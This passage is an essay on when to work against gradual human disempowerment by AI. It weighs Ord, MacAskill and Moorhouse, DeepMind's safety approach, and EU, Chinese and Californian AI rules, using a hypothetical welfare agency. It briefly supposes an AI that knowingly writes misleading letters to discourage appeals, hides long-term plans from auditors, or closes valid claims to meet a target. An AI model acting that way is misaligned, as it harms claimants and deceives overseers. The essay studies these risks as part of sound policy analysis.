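Waiting makes sense only if people will still be able to act later, and Duvenaud expects their political power to shrink. Governments can tolerate marches and blocked roads today because most people have jobs and can't protest all day. Governments also need people at work, so they have to let them move about freely. If 30–40% of people had a huge amount of free time, he thinks a state that allowed as much disruption as today would collapse, so it would restrict protest. Politicians would promise to keep humans in charge, but competition would leave them no workable way to do it, and voters would be frustrated every time. He wants governance, forecasting and coordination to become much better before people lose their actual power.

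People can also lose the skills they would need, as the welfare agency did when its caseworkers retired. *Ten Different Ways* questions whether this leads to total disempowerment. A commenter there raised a narrower worry, that the people who supervise automated alignment research might lose their ability to judge it and approve worthless results. That would affect the tool Davidson hopes to use later.

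Davidson would answer that some people will stay in power and have strong reasons to act. One commenter on the original paper made the objection more concrete, arguing that owners of capital and politicians would still know what their AI systems were doing and could change those systems if the results were obviously bad.

One of the paper's authors replied that many chief executives already don't understand most of what goes on in their companies. The author also expected much of the damage to come from competition. A chief executive can stop a harmful practice in one company, but its competitors will continue it. Politicians already leave some harmful systems in place because of their incentives.

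The reader accepted the point about chief executives but replied that companies still mostly serve their shareholders. The reader also argued that if everyone were starving while the country built gold statues of AI gods, a politician could win an election by promising to stop. The reader could see how power might become concentrated, but not how everyone would lose it, and asked for a plausible story from beginning to end. The author's points about competition don't provide one, but they suggest that a single owner or politician might struggle to reverse the decline.

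Another commenter, under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, made nearly the opposite objection. The commenter argued that if society can't act when millions of people see the problem in front of them, a tiny research community should find it even harder today, when the threat is harder to believe and solutions are harder to find. The commenter imagined a small group in 1990 that foresaw the fake news and democratic backsliding of 2020, and asked whether it could have prevented them with $0.1 billion a year and a mediocre reputation. The reply in the thread addressed only a separate question, how to divide work between gradual disempowerment and takeover.

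The objection is stronger against an early political campaign than against early research. People can respond successfully only if they have power and want to use it. If their power falls while their concern rises, the best time for political action may be in the middle, when people are alarmed and institutions still need them. Researchers who want tools ready by then must start while few people are alarmed.

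### No date to wait for

Anyone who postpones this work has to know when to return to it. *Ten Different Ways* suggests that gradual disempowerment may already be happening through advertising, corporate media and money in politics, and says it is unclear how far back to date its start. It also compares AI to a button that pays $1,000,000 and warms the earth by a fraction of a degree each time someone presses it, so that no single press is an obvious reason to stop even though the warming matters.

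This argument can be taken too far. If the process began with advertising, now is not a special time to start, and nearly any social reform would count as work against it. People who want to wait can also set an artificial starting point. They might agree to return to the problem when software decides half of all benefit claims, or when AI systems show situational awareness or long-term planning. But someone has to watch for whichever signal they choose, so at least the measurements have to come early.

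Long lead times would justify starting more of the work now. People were already making this argument about AI catastrophe in general by 2023. They pointed out that waiting to fully understand COVID-19 before taking any action would have been a mistake, and that adding safety to a system late can be very expensive or impossible. They cited F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller, who reported to the US Department of Defense in 1984 that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development.

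The comparison with COVID-19 fits gradual failure poorly, because infections can double within days, while the welfare agency would lose its caseworkers over years. Early design choices are more relevant, because if the agency's software never records the reasons for its decisions, engineers may be unable to reconstruct them later. But the 1984 report was about aircraft, whose design someone controls, and no one designs a whole economy. Neither Kulveit nor Duvenaud gives a lead time for any project, so it is hard to say how early the work would need to begin.

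### Too few people

Kulveit guesses that fewer than ten economists take gradual disempowerment seriously. He thinks local incentives explain much of the neglect. AI companies grew out of worries about power and technical risks, and they made their plans when influence over the technology seemed sufficient. His example is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes future progress in biology in detail but says little about the economy beyond the need for a broader conversation. Outside the companies, careers and grants follow established ideas about AI risk, and a problem that crosses several disciplines is hard to fund. Kulveit also describes a "flinch", in which capable people follow the argument for a while, then turn to something more comfortable, such as whether machines will ever replace humans at giving massages.

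Kulveit's readers offered simpler explanations: that people have too much to read, that most grand theories about AI and civilisation are bad, and that it is clearer what to do about other threats. Kulveit ends by saying he doesn't know what is really going on.

A shortage of researchers is a reason to start only if new ones could achieve something. One commenter who works on technical alignment couldn't refute the concern but had no idea what to do about it. The commenter had plenty of ideas about alignment and planned to stay in that field, where the work was going well, but suggested that others consider switching. Duvenaud thinks research on sudden loss of control is still massively underfunded. He considers the question of how to align civilisation even more neglected relative to its importance, but much harder to make progress on. He admits that the area isn't neglected in one sense,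 since no one is against better institutions, but he sees a lack of work on institutions that uses language models as a tool and takes seriously how radically AI could change the world.

The idea has become less obscure. By the time *Ten Different Ways* appeared, the Economist and the Guardian had covered it, and the term was common in AI safety. This publicity could bring in more researchers, but they would still need projects to work on.

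### What technical researchers could do

*Position* (2025), the paper's machine learning conference version, calls for technical research as well as governance. But much of the case for starting now concerns governance. Legislators and economists would have to protect the right to protest or keep people's incomes from depending on the state's goodwill. Engineers could build AI that is loyal to its user, but governments might still have to ensure that ordinary people could get it.

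Duvenaud described three projects that computer scientists can work on directly. One is a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which his co-author Deger Turan, head of the forecasting platform Metaculus, is developing with others. They want to make claims such as "people can't advocate for their own interests" measurable. This is difficult because they have to define what it means for a group to want something and work out what would have happened if the group had wanted something else.

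Researchers are also using language models to simulate villages and small economies in more detail than ordinary economic models allow. Duvenaud hopes these simulations will show what makes a political system stable or drives cultural change, although he calls them ridiculously oversimplified. The simulations are the closest thing to a technical response to the shell game, since researchers could weaken several simulated institutions at once and see whether the others still compensated.

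In the third project, Duvenaud and several others, including Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT, are trying to train a language model only on text written before a date such as 1930. They can then measure the probability the model assigns to real headlines from 1940, and improve their forecasting method until it does well. They can then apply the same method to a model trained on text up to 2025 to forecast 2035. This would give forecasters a way to check their methods in a field that relies heavily on analogies. But no decade in the historical data includes machines that could replace people in almost every role, so a method that predicts 1940 well may still fail to predict the effects of such machines, which matter most here.

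The case for starting now is stronger for some of these projects than for others. Newspapers from 1940 will still be available in ten years, so the historical model can wait unless someone needs its forecasts sooner. Simulations may improve as language models do. The index is much harder to postpone, because researchers who want to know how much influence people had before AI took over most decisions will need records from that time.

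## The case for doing some work now and leaving the rest

Some projects, such as the Gradual Disempowerment Index, are much harder to postpone than others, so it makes sense to consider the timing of each kind of work separately. Toby Ord did this for existential risk in general more than ten years before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper, and most of his reasoning also applies to gradual failure.

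### Why the date of an hour's work matters

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord describes five effects that change the value of an hour's work depending on when someone does it. One favors working later and four favor working sooner.

Nearsightedness is the effect that favors delay. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might learn that AI wasn't the greatest danger, that policy work mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved her problem anyway. She couldn't have known this when she started, but starting early made her more exposed to bad luck. An engineer who builds a tool today to find misleading phrases in the welfare agency's refusal letters runs the same risk. In five years claimants may never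 see a letter, because their own AI assistants deal with the agency's software.

Course setting is a reason to start early, because a wrong direction wastes more effort the longer people follow it. Suppose a funder plans to train 200 specialists in auditing single AI models, but most of the danger comes from institutions that weaken one another. A short study showing this would be far more useful before the training than after it.

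Ord uses "self-improvement" to mean a lasting gain in someone's abilities that takes little effort to maintain. A computer scientist who spends a few months learning how benefit appeals work can use that knowledge in every later project, so it makes sense to learn it first. Organisations can improve themselves too, for example by becoming more efficient or less likely to collapse.

Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Ord thinks an hour spent persuading others to join a cause could well produce a hundred hours of later work, at least until the people who are easiest to interest have joined. So few economists work on gradual disempowerment that a single university course on it could have a large effect. But Ord warns that a movement may lose its original values or fall apart if it grows too fast.

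The last effect is serial depth. Some work has to be done in stages, one after another. Finding out whether caseworkers lose their judgement after three years of following recommendations takes three years, however many researchers work on it. They can test ways to restore that judgement only afterwards. Ord is least sure about this effect, because the business examples he knows of suggest starting a couple of years ahead at most. Serial depth may matter more for gradual failure, since much of the research has to wait for people and organisations to change.

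He guesses that specific research done in 2014 could quite plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value. He doesn't derive either number and suggests that quantitative models, some of which others have since built, might improve on his reasoning.

Both guesses assumed that human-level AI was decades away. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher gave the same chance by 2050. That left 25 to 35 years. By March 2026, his own median for transformative AI was 2038, 12 years away. With less time left, researchers can see the threat better and a movement has fewer years to grow, so the difference between the two kinds of work should be smaller now.

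Gradual failure also does not arrive on a single date. Researchers can already study how often caseworkers overrule software, while an economy without human workers is still hard to picture. They could therefore understand the early stages of the process quite well even if they cannot foresee the end clearly.

Ord makes an exception for some early research on specific risks. This research can show whether a risk is credible, win academic respect for the subject, and help with fundraising and recruitment, because a movement that stays abstract for too long is hard to keep together. But he says the reason to do it early is its effect on later work. By that standard, an early study of the welfare agency should be able to change what researchers do next, even if it protects no claimants itself.

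### What later AI can take over

Ord compares human work at different dates, while MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask which human work is worth doing now if AI will later do much of the thinking. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and they list the "grand challenges" this would bring. One of them, value erosion, is based on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues.

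MacAskill and Moorhouse then consider the suggestion that everything except alignment can wait for aligned superintelligence, and they agree with it in some cases. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, extra money spent looking for drugs by hand today makes a difference only until that AI arrives. Similarly, a researcher could spend a year searching the welfare agency's old decisions for patterns of unfair refusals, but a later AI system might do the same work in an afternoon, provided the agency kept the files.

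Their first reason not to wait is that some challenges arrive before AI can manage them. This is partly true of gradual failure. A welfare agency can replace its caseworkers with software that is far from superintelligent, but AI-driven businesses might not outbid people for land and energy until much later. They add that people can sometimes delay the challenge instead, for example by agreeing not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System until superintelligence has helped people decide how to govern space. The welfare agency could similarly keep a fifth of its caseworkers until better advice is available.

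A second reason is that some opportunities close early, and MacAskill and Moorhouse describe three ways this can happen:

- **Precedents.** Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that could affect how many drones they build later. The first large contracts for benefits software could likewise settle whether an automated refusal has to come with reasons.
- **Time lags.** Treaties, new institutions and human training can take years, and superintelligence might not speed them up much. This fits gradual failure best. If the agency needs experienced caseworkers in 2035, it has to train them before then.
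- **The veil of ignorance.** Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will end up with power. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, but whichever country got to superintelligence first would no longer have a reason to share. This fits gradual failure less well, because the owners of AI companies can already guess that they will do better than caseworkers.

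MacAskill and Moorhouse include new competitive pressures, a group that contains value erosion, among the challenges whose windows may close early. They don't say which window applies to value erosion. Time lags seem the most likely, although much of the work they call for, such as staff training, isn't technical.

Third, acting early can change the help people later get from AI. Good data and well-defined questions could make AI useful for a problem several months sooner. For example, the agency could have caseworkers judge a sample of claims without seeing the software's recommendations, so that a later system could learn from their decisions. Developers can also decide now whether an AI adviser will flatter a minister or present unwelcome evidence, and governments can influence who gets access to such advice. This partly answers Kulveit's worry that ordinary people won't have a superhuman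 system that represents them.

These conditions would still matter if AI progressed more slowly than MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. A few months' head start would be worth less, but institutions would spend longer relying on AI that is good enough to replace staff but not to repair the resulting damage. More of the problem of gradual failure would then meet the first condition.

Leaving work to later AI also requires someone to assign it. AI companies say they will redirect AI labour to alignment and security when AI research accelerates, but Wiblin notes that none has committed to a particular fraction. Research on gradual failure would probably have to compete with alignment and security for whatever share the companies provide.

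### DeepMind's rule for deferring risks

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind makes similar choices when it plans its own safety research. For many risks, the paper recommends watching for problems as a product reaches more people and then fixing them. It rejects this approach for risks of significant harm to humanity, because waiting for conclusive evidence could be disastrous. But researchers who prepare without much evidence may study the wrong solution.

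They compromise by working now on risks that foreseeable improvements in AI could bring, and deferring risks that depend on capabilities not yet foreseeable. So they plan for AI systems that do AI research much as people do, but defer the dangers of a system that edits its own weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and most of the new dangers of superintelligence. By the time a deferred risk comes closer, researchers should know more about the capability behind it, or may have found that the worry was unfounded.

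Leaving work for later is safe only if researchers can see the risk coming. Shah and colleagues therefore assume approximate continuity, which means that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. In one study they cite, researchers predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power the model needed. Results on single tasks can jump, but Shah and colleagues found few cases where a model went from guessing to over 90% accuracy in one step. They can tolerate surprises that are rare, fairly small and confined to a narrow ability.

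The assumption doesn't limit how fast AI progresses in calendar time. If AI systems do the research, research effort could grow enormously within a few months, and capabilities would grow with it. Shah and colleagues expect to need AI to speed up safety research too, so that it keeps pace. Otherwise, even if progress were perfectly smooth, a risk deferred today might arrive before anyone had done the work to address it.

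They exclude gradual disempowerment from their approach because they class it as a structural risk, not because the necessary capabilities are too distant. Structural risks arise from the behavior of many people, organisations and AI systems, so fixing one system wouldn't prevent them. Addressing such risks often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer can't supply alone. They also define a structural risk as one whose cause extends over such a long time that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract it". They offer no evidence that this is true of gradual disempowerment, and it is hard to reconcile with their own view that AI progress could accelerate until people had very little time to react.

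If DeepMind applied its rule to gradual failure, it would struggle to justify deferring the work, because the early stages need only better versions of software that agencies can already buy. The rule might never apply, though, because Shah and colleagues don't count a harm as severe if it happens regularly. Agencies regularly refuse benefits by mistake, so each mistake would be treated as something to observe and fix. No single decision would call for precautions, even though thousands of them could add up to a severe loss of human influence.

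Continuity is also less reassuring here, because an organisation can change suddenly while its software improves smoothly. If the agency's software went from slightly less accurate than its caseworkers to slightly more accurate, the agency might stop training new staff, even if the improvement was only one percentage point.

Some gradual failures would come under DeepMind's misalignment work, which covers AI that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. A system that knowingly wrote misleading letters to discourage appeals, when its developer wanted clear ones, would qualify. If the ministry asked for fewer appeals and the developer built software to deliver them, the problem would be structural. Even then, better alignment techniques could help governments require AI to follow vague standards, such as treating claimants fairly. Alignment researchers may therefore produce some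 of the tools needed against gradual failure without a separate project.

### Planning without a date

Dividing the work between now and later would be easier if people knew how much time they had. Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), argues that they don't know and shouldn't pretend to. He counts AI as transformative if it could take over the world when misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for this is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

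Ord warns policymakers against choosing whichever date for transformative AI suits them, and against waiting for the uncertainty to go away, since it probably won't until the events are happening. He wants governments and academics to put more effort into the possibility that transformative AI comes soon, when people are least prepared. But he thinks the people who already work on AI risk may be so focused on the next few years that they neglect projects that take longer to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students.

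He gives the example of a book, which needs about five years to have a real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the expected value it would have if AI weren't a concern. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI takes five to ten years to have an impact, it remains their best option about half the time after they consider AI. However, few people work on AI safety and governance today, so direct work may be more valuable now than after the field has grown.

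Ord's calculation needs adjusting for gradual failure. He treats the book as worthless if transformative AI comes first, but a five-year study of how agencies lose skilled staff might still be useful afterwards. If the study kept half its value in that case, it would have 90% of its original expected value (0.8 plus half of 0.2). But the agencies could lose their staff long before AI is transformative by Ord's definition, so researchers who study them need to track when caseworkers will retire as well as AI forecasts.

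Long waits also change which projects are worth choosing. Ord points out that the leading companies and core technology may be different by 2035, and he advises less enthusiasm for approaches that depend on the details of today's world. For example, a record of how well people decide claims without help would remain useful whichever company supplied the software, while a tool that can inspect only one company's current model might be of no use under the agency's next contract.

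### What to give up

One objection to doing some work now and some later is that it avoids the choice. There are few researchers, and a plan that spreads them across every option may only protect the planners from blame. The mistakes listed in the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (recorded in July 2026) include choosing a plan that minimises regret instead of one that maximises impact, and treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. A vague promise to work both now and later could easily involve both mistakes.

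Suppose a funder employs ten researchers on gradual failure. If Davidson persuaded the funder to wait, most of them would move to more urgent threats, but if Kulveit persuaded it to start now, they would probably all stay. A funder who wanted to do some of the work now and leave the rest might keep four researchers on it and have the other six stop. Two of the four would measure how people make decisions before AI replaces them, one would run short studies to find out which dangers matter most, and one would train newcomers and watch for signs that it was time to do more.

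These numbers are invented, but the six would have to give up real projects. They would stop testing claim-scoring software for secret long-term plans, which such software doesn't make. They would also stop designing detailed safeguards for an economy without human workers and adapting audit tools to each new model version, and they would postpone large simulations of society. Some of this work might be good, and stopping it would be a loss if later AI proved less helpful than expected.

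The funder would also need a way to stop researchers from calling everything groundwork. One test is what a project would lose if it began five years later. A survey of experienced caseworkers could lose its subjects. A better method of searching old files might lose only five years of use, and later AI might invent the method anyway. Small projects can pass the test more easily. In *Gradual disempowerment concrete research projects*, a co-author of the original paper lists ideas and expects that for many of them, a motivated, smart undergraduate could make useful progress in 10 to 20 hours. Stopping a project of that size would free little time for work on takeovers.

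Other projects should wait for a particular event. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on what will count as the start of an intelligence explosion, such as when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. They worry that people may otherwise never agree that something serious is happening, because each step looks modest. Their example would be a poor trigger for most work on gradual failure, since a welfare agency could lose all its caseworkers before or after that point. A better trigger would depend on what the agency does with its software. It would also have to come early enough for the work to be finished in time, and someone would have to notice it.

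None of these authors has sorted the tasks in the table, so the choices are judgements based on their arguments.

| Task | When to do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how well caseworkers decide claims without AI, and how much influence people have over institutions | Now | Nobody can collect these records once the staff and the influence have gone |
| Make decision software store the reasons for each decision | Now | Early designs and contracts are hard to change, and later researchers will need the records |
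| Run short studies of which routes to gradual failure are most likely | Now | They are cheap and could redirect years of other work |
| Train people who understand both public institutions and machine learning | Now | Training takes years, and the skills would be useful in many versions of the threat |
| Agree on triggers and decide who will act on them | Now | An agreement made after the event can't give anyone a warning |
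| Build independent tools for checking fully automated decisions | When caseworkers almost never overrule the software | The agency will soon be tempted to remove them, and the tools must be ready first |
| Test whether an agency's AI hides long-term plans from auditors | When developers first offer agencies AI that can pursue a goal for months | Software that scores one claim at a time has no such plans to hide |
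| Give AI systems most of the research on gradual failure | When they reliably solve test problems whose answers people can check | People need evidence that the research is good as well as convincing |
| Search old decisions for patterns of unfair treatment | Later, unless claimants need the results now | Better AI can do it faster if the files survive |
| Build large simulations of whole societies | Later | Better language models should make them cheaper and more realistic |
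| Design detailed technical safeguards for an economy without human workers | Later | Too little is known about the AI and the institutions involved |

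## Whether uses of AI can still be regulated once the capabilities exist

The case for waiting depends on governments still being able to restrict uses of AI once AI systems have situational awareness and can plan over the long term. People who want to start now doubt this, partly because the institutions that would write and enforce the restrictions may themselves rely on AI by then. Recent laws in the European Union, China and California offer some evidence for both views.

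### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general difficulty of controlling technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time they can see the harm, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, whose members worried most about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

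Davidson's advice to wait relies on the first half of the dilemma, and Kulveit's reply relies on the second. Collingridge advised people to prefer choices whose effects they could monitor and which they could easily reverse if they proved mistaken, since he didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem.

AI could also weaken the governments that have to respond to it. Leicht's *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* argues that specific policies on superintelligence will become viable only after human-level AI is in wide use, because only then will politicians take the subject seriously enough and experts have a clearer view of what comes next. But the same AI could cause mass unemployment, set countries with access to it against countries without, and change the world faster than officials can follow, so governments might be least able to act well at the point when they most want to.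 Leicht therefore recommends preparing governments and labour markets now and leaving the detailed policies for later.

Leicht writes about superintelligence, so only part of his argument applies to gradual failure. Agencies already use software to administer benefits, so legislators don't need to wait for human-level AI to see what it does. His concern about weakened governments applies more directly, since it resembles the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

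### Rules about uses and rules about models

A rule about how AI is used, such as one that lets only a human official refuse a benefit, applies equally to a simple scoring program and to the most advanced model. The EU's AI Act regulates both uses and models. It sets conditions for a list of high-risk uses, and it requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models and do extra testing on the most powerful ones.

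Model-based rules are easier to enforce, because few companies can train the models they cover. They also suit the threat of a power-seeking takeover, where the danger comes from the system itself. They do much less against gradual failure, since the welfare agency could still replace its caseworkers with a model that passed every safety test. The case for waiting therefore depends mostly on use-based rules.

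Rules on particular uses of AI are easiest to write when each program does one job. Suppose instead that the ministry gives the agency a general-purpose agent, an AI system that can do almost any office task by itself, and tells it to cut waiting times to ten days. The agent writes to claimants for missing documents and closes the file of anyone who doesn't reply within a week. It has never scored a claim, and nobody told it to refuse any, but the people whose files it closed get no money. It is unclear whether the agency is using AI to decide benefits, to send letters or to manage a queue.

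Lawmakers have defined uses of AI in several ways, and a general-purpose agent is hard to fit under any of them. The AI Act mostly goes by the purpose the provider intends. A company that sells an agent for general office work isn't selling a benefits system, although an agency that uses it as one can take on the provider's duties. California's new employment law goes by what the output does, and covers software that produces a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, to assist or replace human judgement. This clearly includes a system that recommends firing someone, but perhaps not an agent that keeps changing an employee's shifts until the employee resigns.

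The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban depends partly on what a system does, because it covers both systems meant for this purpose and any system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such images because its provider hasn't put reasonable safeguards in place. A similar rule could cover an agent that foreseeably closes valid benefit claims. It would be harder to enforce, though, because most people can recognise a fake nude image, while only someone who understands benefit claims can tell whether the agent should have closed one.

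### What governments have restricted so far

The time from first proposal to application has ranged from seven months to more than seven years.

| Rule | First proposed | Applies from | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: the first eight banned practices | April 2021 | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| AI Act: listed high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
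| China: human-like AI services | December 2025 | July 2026 | 7 months |
| California: firing and discipline by AI alone | December 2024 | July 2027 | 2 years 7 months |

The AI Act bans a few practices, including social scoring and the use of AI to read employees' emotions at work. It permits high-risk uses if they meet requirements such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists employment, education, law enforcement and essential services among the high-risk areas, and the Act itself mentions decisions about public benefits. So the Act would regulate the welfare agency's software without banning it.

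The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025 (Council of the European Union, *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It moved the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, calls it misleading to say only that the EU delayed the Act, because the Omnibus also added bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026. That is fair, but the delayed duties include those for AI used in benefit decisions.

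There can't be evidence of compliance with duties that don't yet apply. The first eight bans have applied for 20 months, but the Omnibus gives no count of products that companies withdrew or changed because of them. It also clarifies an exemption for existing systems. A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The 2024 Act gave systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply in any case. An agency could therefore delay compliance by almost three years if it buys its software just before the deadline and the design doesn't change significantly.

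China acted much faster. The news site AI Spectrum India reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China had published draft rules on AI services that imitate human personalities, with comments due by 25 January 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, five agencies published the final measures on 10 April, to take effect on 15 July. Providers must warn users about excessive use and intervene when someone seems addicted. They may not encourage dependence that damages real relationships, and they may not train models on sensitive conversations. The website Tech Jacks Solutions notes that the final version excludes customer service bots and productivity tools, so it doesn't cover much of the software that might replace workers.

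Companies responded before the measures took effect. Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents in their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen. According to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*, Doubao had more than 300 million monthly users, and Tencent had already made the same change in June.

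This shows that a determined government can affect a popular use of AI within months. It is weaker evidence that companies complied with the measures. Ma and Zhang (2026) reported in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* that ByteDance told users it was making a "product adjustment", and an observer they interviewed suggested that the companies were also cutting back on features with little commercial value. ByteDance's notice directed users to a separate companion app, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*, so some people may have moved to another product. The companies could also close these features without disrupting their own operations, whereas a welfare agency that had lost its caseworkers couldn't shut down its software without disrupting its work.

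California's law, SB 947, covers a narrower set of decisions. The legislative tracker GovBuddy reproduces the text in *SB 947* (2026). An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer can't use the result if that person can't corroborate it or finds it misleading. The employer must also tell the employee about the system's role. Each violation carries a $500 civil penalty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 30 September 2026, but it doesn't apply until 1 July 2027, so there is no evidence of compliance here either.

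The human check could be weak, because the law allows the reviewer to corroborate a result with the same data that produced it. A manager could compare a low productivity score with the figures behind it, find that they match, and approve the dismissal without asking whether the employee had been ill.

### Resistance to binding rules

SB 947 was the second attempt, after Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. He objected that SB 7 burdened businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" and restricted AI too broadly, the trade publication HR Dive reported. Legislators then narrowed SB 947 as it moved through the legislature. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that they removed workers' right to sue on their own behalf and replaced their right to a copy of the last 12 months of their data with a right to request only a description of it.

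A committee analysis for the California Legislature lists the bill's opponents, which include a broad coalition of industry groups and local governments, among them the League of California Cities. Cities are employers and would have to follow the law themselves. Their opposition is a small example of why some people want to start technical work now, since they worry that public bodies may oppose limits on software they use.

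The EU met more practical resistance. According to the Omnibus, late technical standards and late national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. When the European Commission proposed the delay, it also cited a lack of guidance and compliance tools. Businesses had an obvious interest in more time, but they could also fairly say that they hadn't been told how to comply.

### How fast organisations come to depend on AI

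The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, and the share that say yes has risen since it began asking. Surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey have found that large companies have scaled up their use of AI further than small ones.

But these surveys don't measure dependence. A firm depends on AI when it can't easily go back to working without it, and it can use AI every day without reaching that point. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites a study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But people used generative AI for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours, so most could probably have stopped easily.

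These numbers favor waiting somewhat, because they suggest that many restrictions would still have caused little disruption in 2024. The trend is less reassuring, because EU lawmakers delayed the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months while more firms were taking up AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited the AI Act's strict requirements as one reason adoption in high-stakes work is slow, but those requirements won't apply until the end of 2027.

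### The same ban at three dates

A ban on a use of AI is harder to comply with once an institution depends on that use. Suppose, with invented figures, that the welfare agency has 400 caseworkers who each decide 500 claims a year, and that it refuses 60,000 of its 200,000 claims. A new law lets only a human official refuse a claim. The software can still approve claims by itself, so the agency needs 120 caseworkers to handle the refusals.

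If the ban is passed while caseworkers still decide every claim, the agency doesn't have to hire anyone. It does give up the €6 million a year it would have saved by dismissing those 120 people, at €50,000 each. The ban could also do harm if the software is more accurate than the caseworkers. Nobody yet knows whether the ban is worth having, which is the early half of Collingridge's dilemma.

Five years later, the software decides all claims, and the agency keeps 60 caseworkers for appeals. The ban still costs €6 million a year in salaries, but now the agency has to find 120 people. Perhaps 60 former caseworkers come back at once and spend a year training 60 recruits. The returning staff can handle at most 30,000 refusals that year, so another 30,000 claimants have to wait. If the ministry pays each of them a provisional benefit of €8,000 for the year, the bill could reach €240 million, though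 some of that would go to people who were entitled to it.

After fifteen years, nobody is left who can judge a claim or teach others to do it. If the agency needed three years to train new caseworkers from old files and manuals, 180,000 claims would pile up. Claimants would have waited a year and a half on average by then, so provisional payments would cost more than €2 billion. A government would more likely repeal the ban, or let untrained officials sign whatever refusals the software drafted, which would comply with the law but leave the decisions to the software.

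The early ban would have cost about €90 million over the fifteen years. On these figures, ignoring interest, it would be worth the money if the agency had more than about a 4% chance of needing human decisions again by the end of that period. The real costs could be very different. For instance, the agency might be able to borrow caseworkers from another country, unless agencies everywhere had lost theirs at the same time.

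### A failure made of permitted uses

Even a ban that arrives early and works as intended may not prevent gradual failure. Suppose a human official must make every decision to refuse a claim. The agency can still use AI to sort claims, summarise medical letters, draft reasons and flag files that need attention, because none of these tasks is itself a refusal. The AI Act also exempts some systems in high-risk areas from the high-risk duties if they do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, unless they profile people. After ten years the official may never have read a whole medical file, because the summaries have always been enough to decide the claim.

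The problem is larger outside the agency. A company lets AI do its accounts, a political party uses it to draft policies, and voters ask it which party to support. Legislators would have no good reason to ban any one of these uses, but together the uses could leave institutions with much less need for people. A list of banned uses long enough to prevent that would prohibit most of the useful things AI does. So such a list can slow particular losses, but it probably can't stop the kind of failure Kulveit and colleagues describe.

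Defenders of regulation can reasonably reply that rules don't have to forbid uses of AI. They can instead require an organisation to preserve the abilities it would need to correct a mistake. For example, a government could require every welfare agency to keep a minimum number of caseworkers who can decide claims unaided, let independent auditors examine its decisions, and maintain a tested plan for working without the software. This comes close to Collingridge's own advice, because it keeps mistakes easy to correct even when nobody can predict them.

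A related EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has required banks since January 2025 to plan how they would leave a supplier of critical software without disrupting their business. But a bank can comply by planning to switch to another supplier, so it doesn't have to keep people who could do the work themselves. EU law on human competence in AI has recently become weaker. The AI Act originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. The Omnibus requires them only to support staff in developing that understanding, and explicitly frees them from guaranteeing any particular level of it.

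Such rules would also cost money every year with no visible benefit until something went wrong. A company that kept spare accountants would lose business to competitors that didn't, so the rules would have to cover all competitors, including foreign ones. They would work better for public agencies than for companies, because agencies have fewer competitors. They would do little about culture, since no regulator can require voters to form their opinions without AI.

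### The tools these rules would need

A government could already introduce some of the rules. It could set a minimum number of caseworkers and have them decide a sample of claims without seeing the software's recommendation. Two caseworkers could judge the same claim independently to show how consistent they are. The agency could also switch off its software for a week each year to find out what stops working.

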